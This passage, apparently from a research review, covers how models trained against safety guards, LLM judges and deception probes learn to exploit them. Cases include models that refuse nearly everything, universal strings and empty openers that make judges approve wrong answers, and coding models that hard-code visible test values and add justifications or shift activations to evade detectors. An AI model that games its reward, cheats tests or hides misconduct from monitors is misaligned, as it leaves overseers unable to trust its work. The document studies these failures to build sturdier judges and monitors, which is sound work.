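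Inserted refusal sentences, which Feng and colleagues tested on both guards, are at least one candidate for such a blind spot. The effect was much larger on WildGuard than on Qwen3Guard, reaching 59% of harmful responses in the worst combination of test set and position. Within the Qwen3Guard family, the smallest model lost an average of 7 percentage points more than the 8-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues did not test the 4-billion-parameter version, which provided the reward.

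The hybrid reward's penalty for refusals might not prevent this, because when the largest Qwen3Guard wrongly passed a response, it seldom labelled that response a refusal. Most such responses would then receive neither penalty. But nobody has shown that the trained Qwen model writes responses like these.

The other main explanation is that Qwen3-235B is simply stricter. Suppose it flags everything that WildGuard flags, plus a group of borderline answers. Clear harm would then have fallen from 35.3% to 1.9% and borderline answers from 17.2% to 11.6%, without any change in either judge's reliability. The hybrid reward could easily produce this pattern. It discourages refusals, which are easy to classify, in favour of partial answers to harmful requests, where content policies differ most. (The Qwen Team does not specify whether "controversial" counts as unsafe in the hybrid formula. If it doesn't,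 borderline answers escape the penalty altogether.)

Judges differ in how strictly they grade Qwen3-4B, even before it is trained against a guard. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the untrained model on WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful prompts, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode rated only 27% of its answers safe. In the Qwen Team's tests, Qwen3-235B rated 44% to 48% safe and WildGuard rated 59% to 65% safe. The two teams may have sampled the answers differently, which could account for part of the gap between their results.

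Some of the 13.5% may also be false alarms. Qwen3-235B flagged only 0.3% of the guard-only model's answers, but a judge that reliably recognizes refusals may still flag harmless discussion of a dangerous subject.

Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of the reward. Votes from several Qwen models, including Qwen3-235B, supplied labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, so the guard may have learned some of Qwen3-235B's mistakes. If so, both could miss the same harmful answers, and the true rate could be higher than 13.5%.

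The published figures fit all of these explanations, but human labels could distinguish between them. The two judges must disagree on at least 11.6% of the answers, or roughly 250, which a small group could read and label in a few days. The group would also need to label a sample of the answers that both judges passed, to check for misses that the judges share.

### Other ways to make refusal costly

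Several other teams have run into the refusal problem and solved it differently. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model called TARS to reason before answering. In early runs that used only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. This makes it less likely that the Qwen result was specific to one guard or one model.

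Kim and colleagues reduced needless refusals by mixing in harmless prompts and scoring the answers to those only for helpfulness. Including harmless prompts that sounded dangerous reduced these refusals further. They also tried scoring answers to the harmful prompts for helpfulness, which gave a similar balance between safety and refusal but a narrower range of balances to choose from.

For the harmful prompts, the reward came from a moderation service that scores an answer from 0 to 1 in each of several harm categories. If s is the highest of these scores, the reward was

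1 if s < 0.1,
1 − s otherwise.

Kim and colleagues chose the threshold to give the model more freedom to explore. The threshold should also remove one incentive to exploit the classifier. A harmful answer that wrongly scores 0.01 gets no more reward than a harmless one that scores 0.08, so the reward does not favor the classifier's most confident misses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model together in a system called WaltzRL. One copy answers the user. The other, the adviser, suggests a revision if it judges the answer unsafe or needlessly cautious. An answer earns 1 if WildGuard labels it harmless and it does not refuse a benign request, and 0 otherwise. The adviser earns a reward when its suggestion improves the other model's score. Half of the 20,000 training prompts were attacks and half were benign requests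 that models tend to refuse.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them harder to recognize, and benign ones to make them look suspicious. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request harmfully or refuses a benign one. A classifier such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard determines the outcome.

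Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models that can look up written safety rules when a request seems risky, a method they call ASCL. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards for both safety and compliance.

These systems treat refusals quite differently:

| System | Reward for refusing a harmful request | Reward for refusing a benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen hybrid | At most −5 | No benign prompts in training |
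| TARS | Full safety reward | Low helpfulness score |
| WaltzRL | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Self-RedTeam | Bonus | Penalty |
| ASCL | 1.5 of 1.5 | 0.5 of 1.5 |

Except in the Qwen hybrid, refusing a harmful request still scores well, and the benign prompts keep the model from refusing everything. This should weaken the incentive to find harmful answers that the guard misses. Such an answer earns 1 in WaltzRL, the same as a plain refusal, but in the Qwen hybrid it may earn many points more than a refusal.

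The drawback is that the model may refuse when it could have helped safely. The model also has to tell harmful requests from benign ones, and so does whoever assigns the reward. WaltzRL labels each prompt according to the dataset it came from. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes new prompts, and the classifier has to label them too. If the classifier mistakes a well-disguised harmful request for a benign one, the defender loses reward for correctly refusing it.

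OpenAI has moved further away from training models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative to the request. A yes/no guard, by contrast, gives minor and serious lapses the same score. The paper reports that this training made answers to dual-use requests safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures less severe.

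Rewriting the request is another way to avoid refusing it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, trained a guard that rejects only clearly harmful requests and rewrites borderline ones to remove the harmful part. WildGuard rewards safe rewrites, and a second model rewards those that lead to useful answers. When the training set contained too many requests that were hard to improve, the guard copied the original request, which still earned the reward. Shen and colleagues therefore left out the hardest of these requests.

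### Who grades the trained model

The reported results for these systems are very good, but their significance depends on the judge. On WildJailbreak's attack prompts, WaltzRL cut the share of unsafe answers from 39.0% to 4.6%. On a set of benign requests that models often refuse, it cut refusals from 45.3% to 9.9%. The same classifier, WildGuard, was used for both measurements and for the reward.

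The drop in refusals is fairly convincing because refusals are comparatively easy to recognize. The 4.6% is probably too low. When Feng and colleagues measured WildGuard on its own test set, it caught 67% of the harmful responses, and dividing 4.6% by that recall gives about 7%. Even this estimate assumes that training against WildGuard didn't change its recall, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The team applied Llama Guard 4 to some of the comparison models, but only as an extra filter, and WildGuard still did the grading.

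ASCL has the same weakness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average safety across five test sets rose from 66% to 99%, while needless refusals stayed at about 6%. Both results come from Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward for safety and refusals. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

Shen and colleagues used WildGuard to judge the rewritten requests, but Llama Guard 3 for their jailbreak tests. Kim and colleagues tested TARS under four kinds of attack and graded it with the HarmBench classifier, which was not part of the reward. TARS balanced safety and compliance better than a Llama model five times its size. A result from a separate classifier is stronger evidence than a score from the guard used as the reward, though both classifiers can miss some of the same harmful responses.

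Self-RedTeam's mathematical guarantee also depends on the reward model that judges the answers. Liu and colleagues assume that refusals always score zero and harmful answers score below zero. If the defender gave a negative-scoring answer to some prompt, the attacker would keep using that prompt until the defender switched to refusing, which scores higher. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, no answer therefore scores below zero. This guarantees safety only as the reward model measures it. The theorem doesn't rule out harmful answers that the reward model mistakenly scores at zero or above.

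No one appears to have hand-labelled the outputs of any of these guard-rewarded models for harm after training. The human ratings in the 2021 study come closest, but they concern rude language from models that the researchers filtered and steered without reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's evaluations of safe completions, people preferred the new models to refusal-trained ones, but that preference does not show how often the judge behind the reward passed a harmful answer. To measure that, people would have to read a random sample of the answers that the judge approved.

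## Short strings that win approval on almost any input

Researchers can check a model's answers to math problems against reference solutions, so they can see when training has taught the model to fool its judge. Several of the clearest cases involve a universal string, a single text that flips a judge's verdict on many different inputs.

The judges in these training runs grade correctness, mostly in mathematics, and none of them is a safety guard. Their serious error is a false approval, which means judging a wrong answer correct. The papers call this a false positive because "positive" means "judged correct". The corresponding error in a safety guard is a miss.

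### One discovery, every prompt

Suppose a model writes a certain phrase once in 10,000 answers, and a training run scores four answers to each of 30,000 prompts. If the phrase makes the judge wrongly approve answers to every prompt, the run will reward it about 12 times, even if training never makes it more common. If it works on only one prompt, the expected number of rewards is 0.0004, so the run will almost certainly never reward it.

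A universal string also spreads more easily once the model has produced it, because a reward on one prompt makes the string more likely on other prompts, where it is rewarded again. The shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment spread in much the same way.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in reinforcement learning, cites a study that reversed the judge's verdicts on a fraction of the questions. Training still worked with up to 40% of the questions reversed, though it was sometimes delayed, and one Llama model collapsed at 30%. At 40%, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so solving the problems still earns more than repeating a stock phrase. A universal string that fools the judge, by contrast, can earn nearly 1 on every question without solving any of them.

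### A training run that ended in empty openers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

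To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same short phrase, one that normally introduces a line of reasoning, and wrote nothing more. Thirteen such phrases made up more than 99% of the answers. The judge rated about 90% of these empty answers correct.

The run included a KL penalty with β at 0.01, which was much too weak to prevent this. If the starting model writes only an opener once in 10,000 answers, a model that writes nothing else has a divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2. The penalty is then 0.09, compared with a reward of about 0.9. By this reckoning the opener pays better than honest work unless the model can solve about 80% of the questions. (The team also rescaled its rewards, so the comparison is only rough.)

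Zhao and colleagues then tried ten answers with no content on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were opening phrases, and others were only punctuation or a blank space.

| Judge | False approvals, average | False approvals, worst case | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 0.90 |
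| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, also trained on openers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The worst case is the result for the most successful string on the question set where it did best. The last column gives Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) on 500 ordinary answers that five of the researchers had graded by hand.

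By that measure, Qwen2.5-72B was nearly as good a judge as GPT-4o, yet it approved two thirds of the empty answers. The human-graded answers were a model's real attempts at the problems, so almost none of them could have exposed this flaw.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best combination of accuracy and resistance, and false approvals rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution, rather than the submitted answer, with the reference. They tested this by removing the question from the judge's input. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false approval rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions.

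The team also let judges reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. A majority vote corrects random errors but can't be expected to correct one that a judge makes nearly every time.

### Retraining the judge on first sentences

To repair the flaw, the researchers started from 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test strings was among these sentences. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data to produce Master-RM-7B.

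The last three rows of the table suggest that most of the drop in false approvals came from ordinary grading data, which cut the average from 13% to 1.1%, although the grading prompt changed too. The added sentences cut the average further, to 0.1%, and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with the human graders barely changed, so the new judge had not simply become stricter about everything.

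### Two numbers behind a verdict

Ten hand-picked strings can show that a weakness exists, but not how many other strings would work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) searched for more automatically. The main judges it attacked reply with one word, "Yes" to mark an answer correct or "No" to mark it wrong.

Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The verdict depends on the difference between two of these:

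F = z_No − z_Yes = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b.

Here h is a list of a few thousand numbers that the model computes from its entire input, w_No and w_Yes are fixed weights for the two words, and b is a constant. The judge rejects the answer when F is above zero. The odds of "No" against "Yes" are e^F, so an F of 3 means a 95% probability of "No". If adding a string shifts h so that F drops from 3 to −1, the probability of "Yes" rises to 73%. A string is universal when it shifts h enough to bring F below zero on many inputs.

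In three models, successful strings caused shifts largely along one main direction. That direction aligned weakly with "Yes", but much more strongly than chance would predict. Li and colleagues examined only strings that had worked, so they present this as a description of those strings rather than an explanation of why they worked.

### Fluent strings and improbable ones

Some of these strings are far more likely than others to turn up in training. Perplexity measures this as, roughly, the number of equally likely options for each token. The fluent strings had perplexities of about 1 to 100, while strings from gradient search, which requires a model's weights, had perplexities of a million to a hundred million.

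A three-token string with a perplexity of a million has a probability of one in 10^18, so no training run would produce it by chance. At a perplexity of 10, the probability is one in a thousand. The comparison uses the most natural string of each kind for each question, so many fluent strings are less likely than these figures suggest. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reaches a similar conclusion from its training runs, in which models exploited the verifiers' leniency toward behaviour the models could reach.

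Li and colleagues first replaced the whole answer with a string. They tested six general chat models on four sets of questions, and the false-approval rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. This rate is the share of questions on which at least one string from a large pool won approval. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the pool held 936 strings. The best string won approval on 33% of the questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on 99.85%. The median string across almost all the combinations won approval on 30%.

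The rates for single strings matter more for training, because a model gains from any string that earns more reward than its own attempts. A model that solves 15% of its problems could double its reward by always giving a string that works 30% of the time. On Qwen3-30B, one everyday word won approval 50% to 87% of the time when it replaced a wrong answer, depending on the question set.

In a second test, the string followed a short wrong answer instead of replacing it. The table gives averages over the four question sets, and a question again counts as lost if any string worked.

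| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (built on Llama 3 8B) | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 6% | 0% |

Some judges had smaller pools in the second test, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a visible wrong answer seems to give most judges enough evidence to reject it. The wider search also shows that Master-RM-7B is slightly less resistant than the original ten strings suggested.

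The strings exploit at least two weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested judges on a set of strings found with other model families, then removed every string that contained formatting marks, role names or words such as "answer" and "yes". False approvals by Omni-Judge fell from 30% to 1.4%, but those by Qwen3-30B fell only from 98% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also triggered them. Cleaning such marks out of the input before judging therefore did not help Qwen3-30B.

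Newer judges can have similar flaws. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) gave the commercial judge Jev 200 answers that mentioned the correct value early on but ended with a wrong one, and instructed it to grade the final answer. When the software sent the parts of the request in alphabetical order, adding one punctuation mark raised Jev's false approvals from 1% to 26%. In the original order, Jev approved none of the answers with or without the mark. Jev passed the basic accuracy checks in both orders, so those checks did not reveal the flaw. Liu observed no false approvals from GPT-6 Sol in either order, but the test covered only one kind of edit.

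### Hardening with the strings themselves

Li and colleagues also used their pools of strings to make judges more resistant, training them further on 10,000 examples, half of which the judges should approve and half reject. The examples to reject included the strings alone and embedded in plausible solutions. The researchers then tested the judges on strings from model families that had contributed nothing to the training.

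After hardening, Qwen3-30B's false approvals fell from 98% to 0.4%, and it still approved 99.9% of correct answers. A second search with different random choices produced 3,954 new strings, which drew false approvals from the hardened judge on 10% of the questions. Hardening had removed most of the weakness, but the 0.4% figure understated what remained.

The same method failed on Omni-Judge, where false approvals rose from 30% to 32%. A few similar kinds of string made up most of its training pool, leaving few examples of the others. Li and colleagues sorted the pool into nine kinds and gave each equal weight, which reduced the rate to 10%.

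The choice of strings mattered more than their number. Training on ten strings that covered all nine kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate to 4%. Training on the ten that had worked on the most prompts raised it to 98%, more than three times the rate before this training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values may be unreliable, but the gap between 4% and 98% is probably too large to be due to chance.

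### Ten runs with each judge

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model in training would find such strings by itself, which the fixed-string tests do not show. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with the original judge and ten with the hardened one, first on 500 MATH problems and then on 500 from GSM8K. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of them.

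| | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False approvals per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False approvals per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Answers actually correct | 15% | 19% | 6% | 13% |

The means exaggerate the typical damage. One GSM8K run alone had 5,629 false approvals, which is why its group's mean is nearly eight times its median. The difference between the judges is nonetheless clear in the medians and in the number of collapsed runs. (A simple matching rule decided which answers were correct, so the accuracy figures are approximate.)

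With the original judge, 88% of the 13,190 false approvals went to completely empty answers, so the model mostly had not learned the strings the search had found. Fewer than 300 answers clearly resembled one kind of string in the pool, fragments of the text that marks turns in a chat. Hardening still cut false approvals of empty answers from 11,594 to 74, so its effect extended beyond the strings used in training.

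A collapse could be fast. In one run, the model wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps and only empty answers by step 170. At 16 answers a step, the change took about 320 answers. A developer who reviewed samples only every hundred steps would probably have missed the transition.

Hardening the judge removed the reward for degenerate answers but did not always prevent them. Three of the twenty runs with the hardened judge still ended with very short or empty answers, although the judge wrongly approved few of them.

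### Judges that passed one test and failed the other

Reward hacking persisted in two other setups without a hardened judge. In the first, Li and colleagues replaced the small model with Qwen2.5-7B and kept the original Qwen3-30B judge. Three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false approvals, all below the threshold for collapse, and 85% of the approved answers were correct. A stronger model can get more reward by solving the problems, which probably reduces the advantage of an exploit.

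The second setup used a different judge, General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. All five runs collapsed, and the judge wrongly approved about half of the 8,000 answers in each. When the small model's answer broke off before reaching a result, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the answer.

General-Verifier was one of the most resistant judges in the fixed-string test, with a false approval rate below 4% on every question set. Omni-Judge was among the more vulnerable, but runs against it did not collapse, because the small model never produced the chat fragments that it wrongly approves.

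| Judge used as the reward | Fooled by fixed strings | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B, hardened | 0.4% | 0 of 10 runs collapsed |
| General-Verifier | 1% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge, original | 86% | No collapse |

The second row uses the strings held out from hardening, and the others use each judge's full pool. A fixed-string test predicted the outcome correctly for Qwen3-30B and incorrectly for the other two judges. *Checking the Checkers* lists a similar case, in which a reward model resisted gradient attacks but a model in training still learned to exploit it.

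### What carries over to safety guards

Li and colleagues chose to leave safety filters out of their work, and much of their result does not apply to such filters. A guard that passes a contentless opener has made no error, because the opener is a harmless reply to a dangerous request, even though it would be a wrong answer to a math problem. In this respect, the closest safety equivalent of the collapsed runs is the Qwen model that learned to refuse almost everything. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and grade their own solution. Safety guards cannot make this mistake because they have no reference answer.

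For guards, the relevant case is therefore a string that accompanies harmful text and makes the guard pass it, and the numbers for strings that replace the answer are irrelevant. The form of a guard's verdict doesn't rule this case out. ShieldGemma's score, for example, depends on the difference between two logits, just as F does.

There is direct evidence that such strings exist. In *Know Thy Judge*, the long refusal-like passages that made WildGuard pass all 50 harmful texts came close to being universal for that guard. *PRP* (2024) had already attacked guard models with universal perturbations, which are additions that work across many inputs. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found short suffixes that flipped 43% of Jev's verdicts on unseen documents. On one set of AI-agent records, they flipped 30% of its "unsafe" verdicts, while neutral filler of the same length barely moved its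 scores.

A string that makes one guard more lenient may make another stricter. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fixed statement that made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged, but made Prompt Guard 2, which looks for hidden instructions, more suspicious. Related judges are less likely to differ like this. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* tests, strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fooled a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. The reward model gave high scores to 38% of bad responses with no string added, and to an average of 81% with the best string of each length. A second guard from the same family may therefore be a poor check on the first.

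None of these studies trained a model against a safety guard to see whether it would discover a universal string. Whether it would pay to use one depends on the reward. In the earlier example of the Qwen hybrid reward, a harmful answer earns 3 if the guard misses it and −10 if the guard catches it, while a harmless alternative earns 2. If a string makes the guard miss a share s of harmful answers, they earn on average

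3s − 10(1 − s),

which exceeds 2 only if s is above 92%. If a caught answer earned 0 instead of −10, the string would pay from 67%. A heavy penalty thus protects against strings that work only some of the time, unless the model learns to recognize the prompts on which they do.

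## Training against a deception detector

A model rewarded only for harmlessness can pass its guard classifier by refusing, as Qwen3-4B did. Training is riskier when misconduct can earn a second reward, because it then favours whatever misconduct the classifier misses. Researchers have studied this case with deception detectors, on tasks where a program or a written record can show whether the model cheated or lied.

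The most direct study is *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. It trained chat models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and reduced the reward whenever a detector found signs of deception.

### A coding task that rewards cheating

The tasks are short Python problems from MBPP, a public collection. The model sees one test and earns the task reward if its program passes. Other, hidden tests do not affect the reward. In one problem, the program has to add up the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and the visible test checks that the answer for n = 2 is 28. A program that returns 28 for every input passes the visible test but fails the hidden tests.

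Models learn this trick easily. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, adapted the environment and trained Llama 3.1 8B in it without a detector. After 120 steps, 98% of its programs passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. Their version slightly penalizes longer code, which gives a one-line cheat a small advantage.

The detector is a probe, a small linear classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. To build the training data, Taufeeque and colleagues collected true and false statements by chat models, followed each with a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully, and filled in the answer "Yes", which is honest after a true statement and a lie after a false one. They used the activations at the word "Yes" to train the probe to distinguish the honest answers from the lies. The training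 data contained no examples of cheating on code, but the probe still separated cheating programs from honest ones well.

Training then maximized

task reward − λ × probe score − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where λ sets the strength of the detector penalty.

An ordinary guard model has its own weights and receives only text. The probe here uses the activations of the model being trained, so its score can fall either because the model writes different text or because the model represents the same text differently.

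### Four possible outcomes

To separate these, Taufeeque and colleagues also ran the trained model's text through the original model and applied the probe there. The original model's weights do not change, so only a change in the text can evade this second check.

| Outcome | Does the program cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Not flagged | Not flagged |
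| Openly deceptive | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Obfuscated outputs | Yes | Not flagged | Not flagged |

(The paper calls the last outcome an "obfuscated policy".)

Obfuscated outputs usually contain a justification for the cheat. Gemma 3 27B wrote that returning a fixed value was common practice, and Gemma 3 12B followed its program with many lines of praise for its own answer. Llama 3 70B instead warned the user that its function was a hack that would pass a single test, and then supplied the hack. The warning is true, so a deception detector could correctly give it a low score even though the program still cheats. A guard that penalizes harmful answers could have the same problem if a model adds accurate warnings to them.

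Only obfuscated outputs are directly relevant to text-based guards such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, because these separate classifiers receive only the trained model's text, not its activations. Obfuscated activations matter for safety classifiers that run on the chatbot's own activations.

### How the settings changed the outcome

The outcome depended on both the detector penalty and the KL coefficient. Without the penalty, models learned to cheat, and some of the cheating no longer triggered the probe because the models' activations had changed. Adding the penalty led to obfuscated outputs. Raising the penalty and the KL coefficient together made more of the trained models honest, and training with β at 0.1 produced honest models reliably. These models performed about as well as models trained without any incentive to cheat, so they had not given up on the tasks.

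Zhou and Tao report that at the other end of the range, with β at 0.0001, cheating and evasion of the probe were common in the Atlas runs. The two published abstracts differ slightly on the main result. The ICML version says that high settings "reliably yield" honesty, while FAR.AI's version says only that they "can yield" it.

A rough calculation shows why the two coefficients may work best together. Suppose the original model writes a plain cheat once in 100 answers, and a cheat with an elaborate justification once in a million. A model that always writes plain cheats has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6, which gives a KL penalty of 0.46 when β is 0.1. That is less than a task reward of 1, so the KL penalty alone would not stop plain cheating, but the detector penalty can, because the probe catches it. Always adding the elaborate justification gets past the probe, but the divergence rises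 to 13.8 and the KL penalty to 1.38, which is more than the task reward. With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty would be only 0.0014, and the justified cheat would keep nearly all of the task reward.

This protection depends on how rarely the original model writes evasive text. If it already writes justifications for its cheats fairly often, the KL penalty is no larger for those cheats than for plain ones.

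### Why activations can drift without a penalty

*The Obfuscation Atlas* attributes obfuscated activations to drift during reinforcement learning, which occurs with or without a detector penalty. It reports that the penalty encourages only obfuscated outputs, and gives a theoretical argument for expecting this from the usual training methods.

The reason lies in how these methods calculate an update. Write r(y) for the task reward of text y, d for the probe's score and π(y) for the probability that the model produces y. Leaving out the KL term, the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

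average of [(r(y) − λd) × ∇log π(y)] − λ × average of [∇d].

The first part makes high-reward texts more probable, while the second would change the weights so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Reinforcement learning of this kind computes only the first part because it treats the score as a fixed number for a finished text, so the update does not directly optimize the activations.

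In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen trained a model against a harmfulness probe by passing gradients through the probe into the model's weights. When the probe was fixed, its training loss fell to zero, but the model's harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but its behaviour had changed much less.

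Taufeeque and colleagues describe drift without a penalty as a change in the model's beliefs. If training keeps rewarding programs that return a fixed answer, the model may come to represent them as proper solutions. When it then answers "Yes" to the question about truthfulness, its activations resemble those of an honest answer. The probe's boundary comes from the original model, which still represented such programs as dishonest.

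Other studies confirm that probes can lose accuracy through training unrelated to them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fine-tuned two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions, safety data and privacy data. Fixed probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the relevant distinction, but in a different direction.

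Activations can also move a long way without harming a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with later models built from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.03. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction, and much of the change was in other directions. In a preliminary check, the reinforcement-learning versions of these models had barely moved. Training without a penalty can therefore shift activations enough to make a probe fail, but it is far from certain to do so.

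### Runs in which the penalty seems to cause drift

A later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), contradicts the claim that the penalty encourages only obfuscated outputs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on harder programming problems, where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. A correct program and a successful cheat each earned 3.5 points, and a flag from the detector subtracted 3. The researchers trained the probe on much the same deception data as in the Atlas and repeated each setting ten times.

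Most runs against the probe still ended in cheating. The model first found cheats that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted later. The researchers measured drift as the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model for the same text. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). The shift was concentrated at the probe's layer and a nearby earlier layer.

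The drift could still be a side effect of learning to cheat. Wong and colleagues found no drift when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, even though some of those runs also ended in cheating. But the cheating answers in those runs had low probe scores from the start, so the scores had little room to fall.

Stronger evidence comes from a run in which the model never learned to cheat. The researchers set the probe to be so sensitive that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By the end it flagged almost none, and the activations had drifted by about −0.2. When the researchers tested the probe on cheating programs from other runs, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. A change in the model's beliefs about cheating cannot easily explain this, because the model had not been rewarded for cheating. This is a single run, but a second probe,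 trained on examples of this particular cheat, gave a similar result. It suppressed cheating in new runs while the activations drifted by −0.32.

The gradient argument rules out a direct push on the activations, but it leaves room for an indirect one. An update that makes unflagged texts more probable changes the shared weights, and may also change how the model represents flagged texts. The settings differ too. Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001, so their runs do not test the region around 0.1 where Taufeeque and colleagues found reliable honesty. (Coefficients from different training systems are only roughly comparable.)

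Earlier studies that rewarded evasion directly had already found that models can learn to hide from activation probes.

### Detectors that judge the text

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI used a language model to monitor another model's written reasoning and penalized signs of intent to cheat. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, such a penalty can fail to suppress the cheating and instead produce reasoning that conceals it. In the Atlas's terms, such reasoning is an obfuscated output.

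Wong and colleagues also trained against a text judge, which is closer to a safety guard than a probe is. Qwen3-235B scored each program for signs of cheating, with instructions not to trust any accompanying explanations. Even so, 29% of cheating programs in monitored runs had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations were detectably but very weakly linked, statistically, to the judge's mistakes, so by themselves they account for little of the evasion.

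In the three runs Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy on cheats fell by 43%. On the same programs, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, not used in the training, fell by between 30% and 34%. This is direct evidence that a model trained against one judge can learn to fool others, and it weakens the case for using a second judge as an independent check. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges, or judges given better instructions, might have stayed accurate.

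The size of the penalty explains part of these failures without any learned evasion. Before training, the probe caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of other programs. A cheat earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if caught, for an average of about 2. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.3 points on average, including half a point for any program that ran. The judge caught 67% of cheats, which made the average rewards for cheating and honest work almost equal, so even a modest drop in recall was enough to make cheating earn more.

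Simulated detectors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% matched or outperformed the real probe and judge, which were 76% and 86% accurate before training. The theory of random and consistent errors predicts this result.

### How accurate the detector has to be

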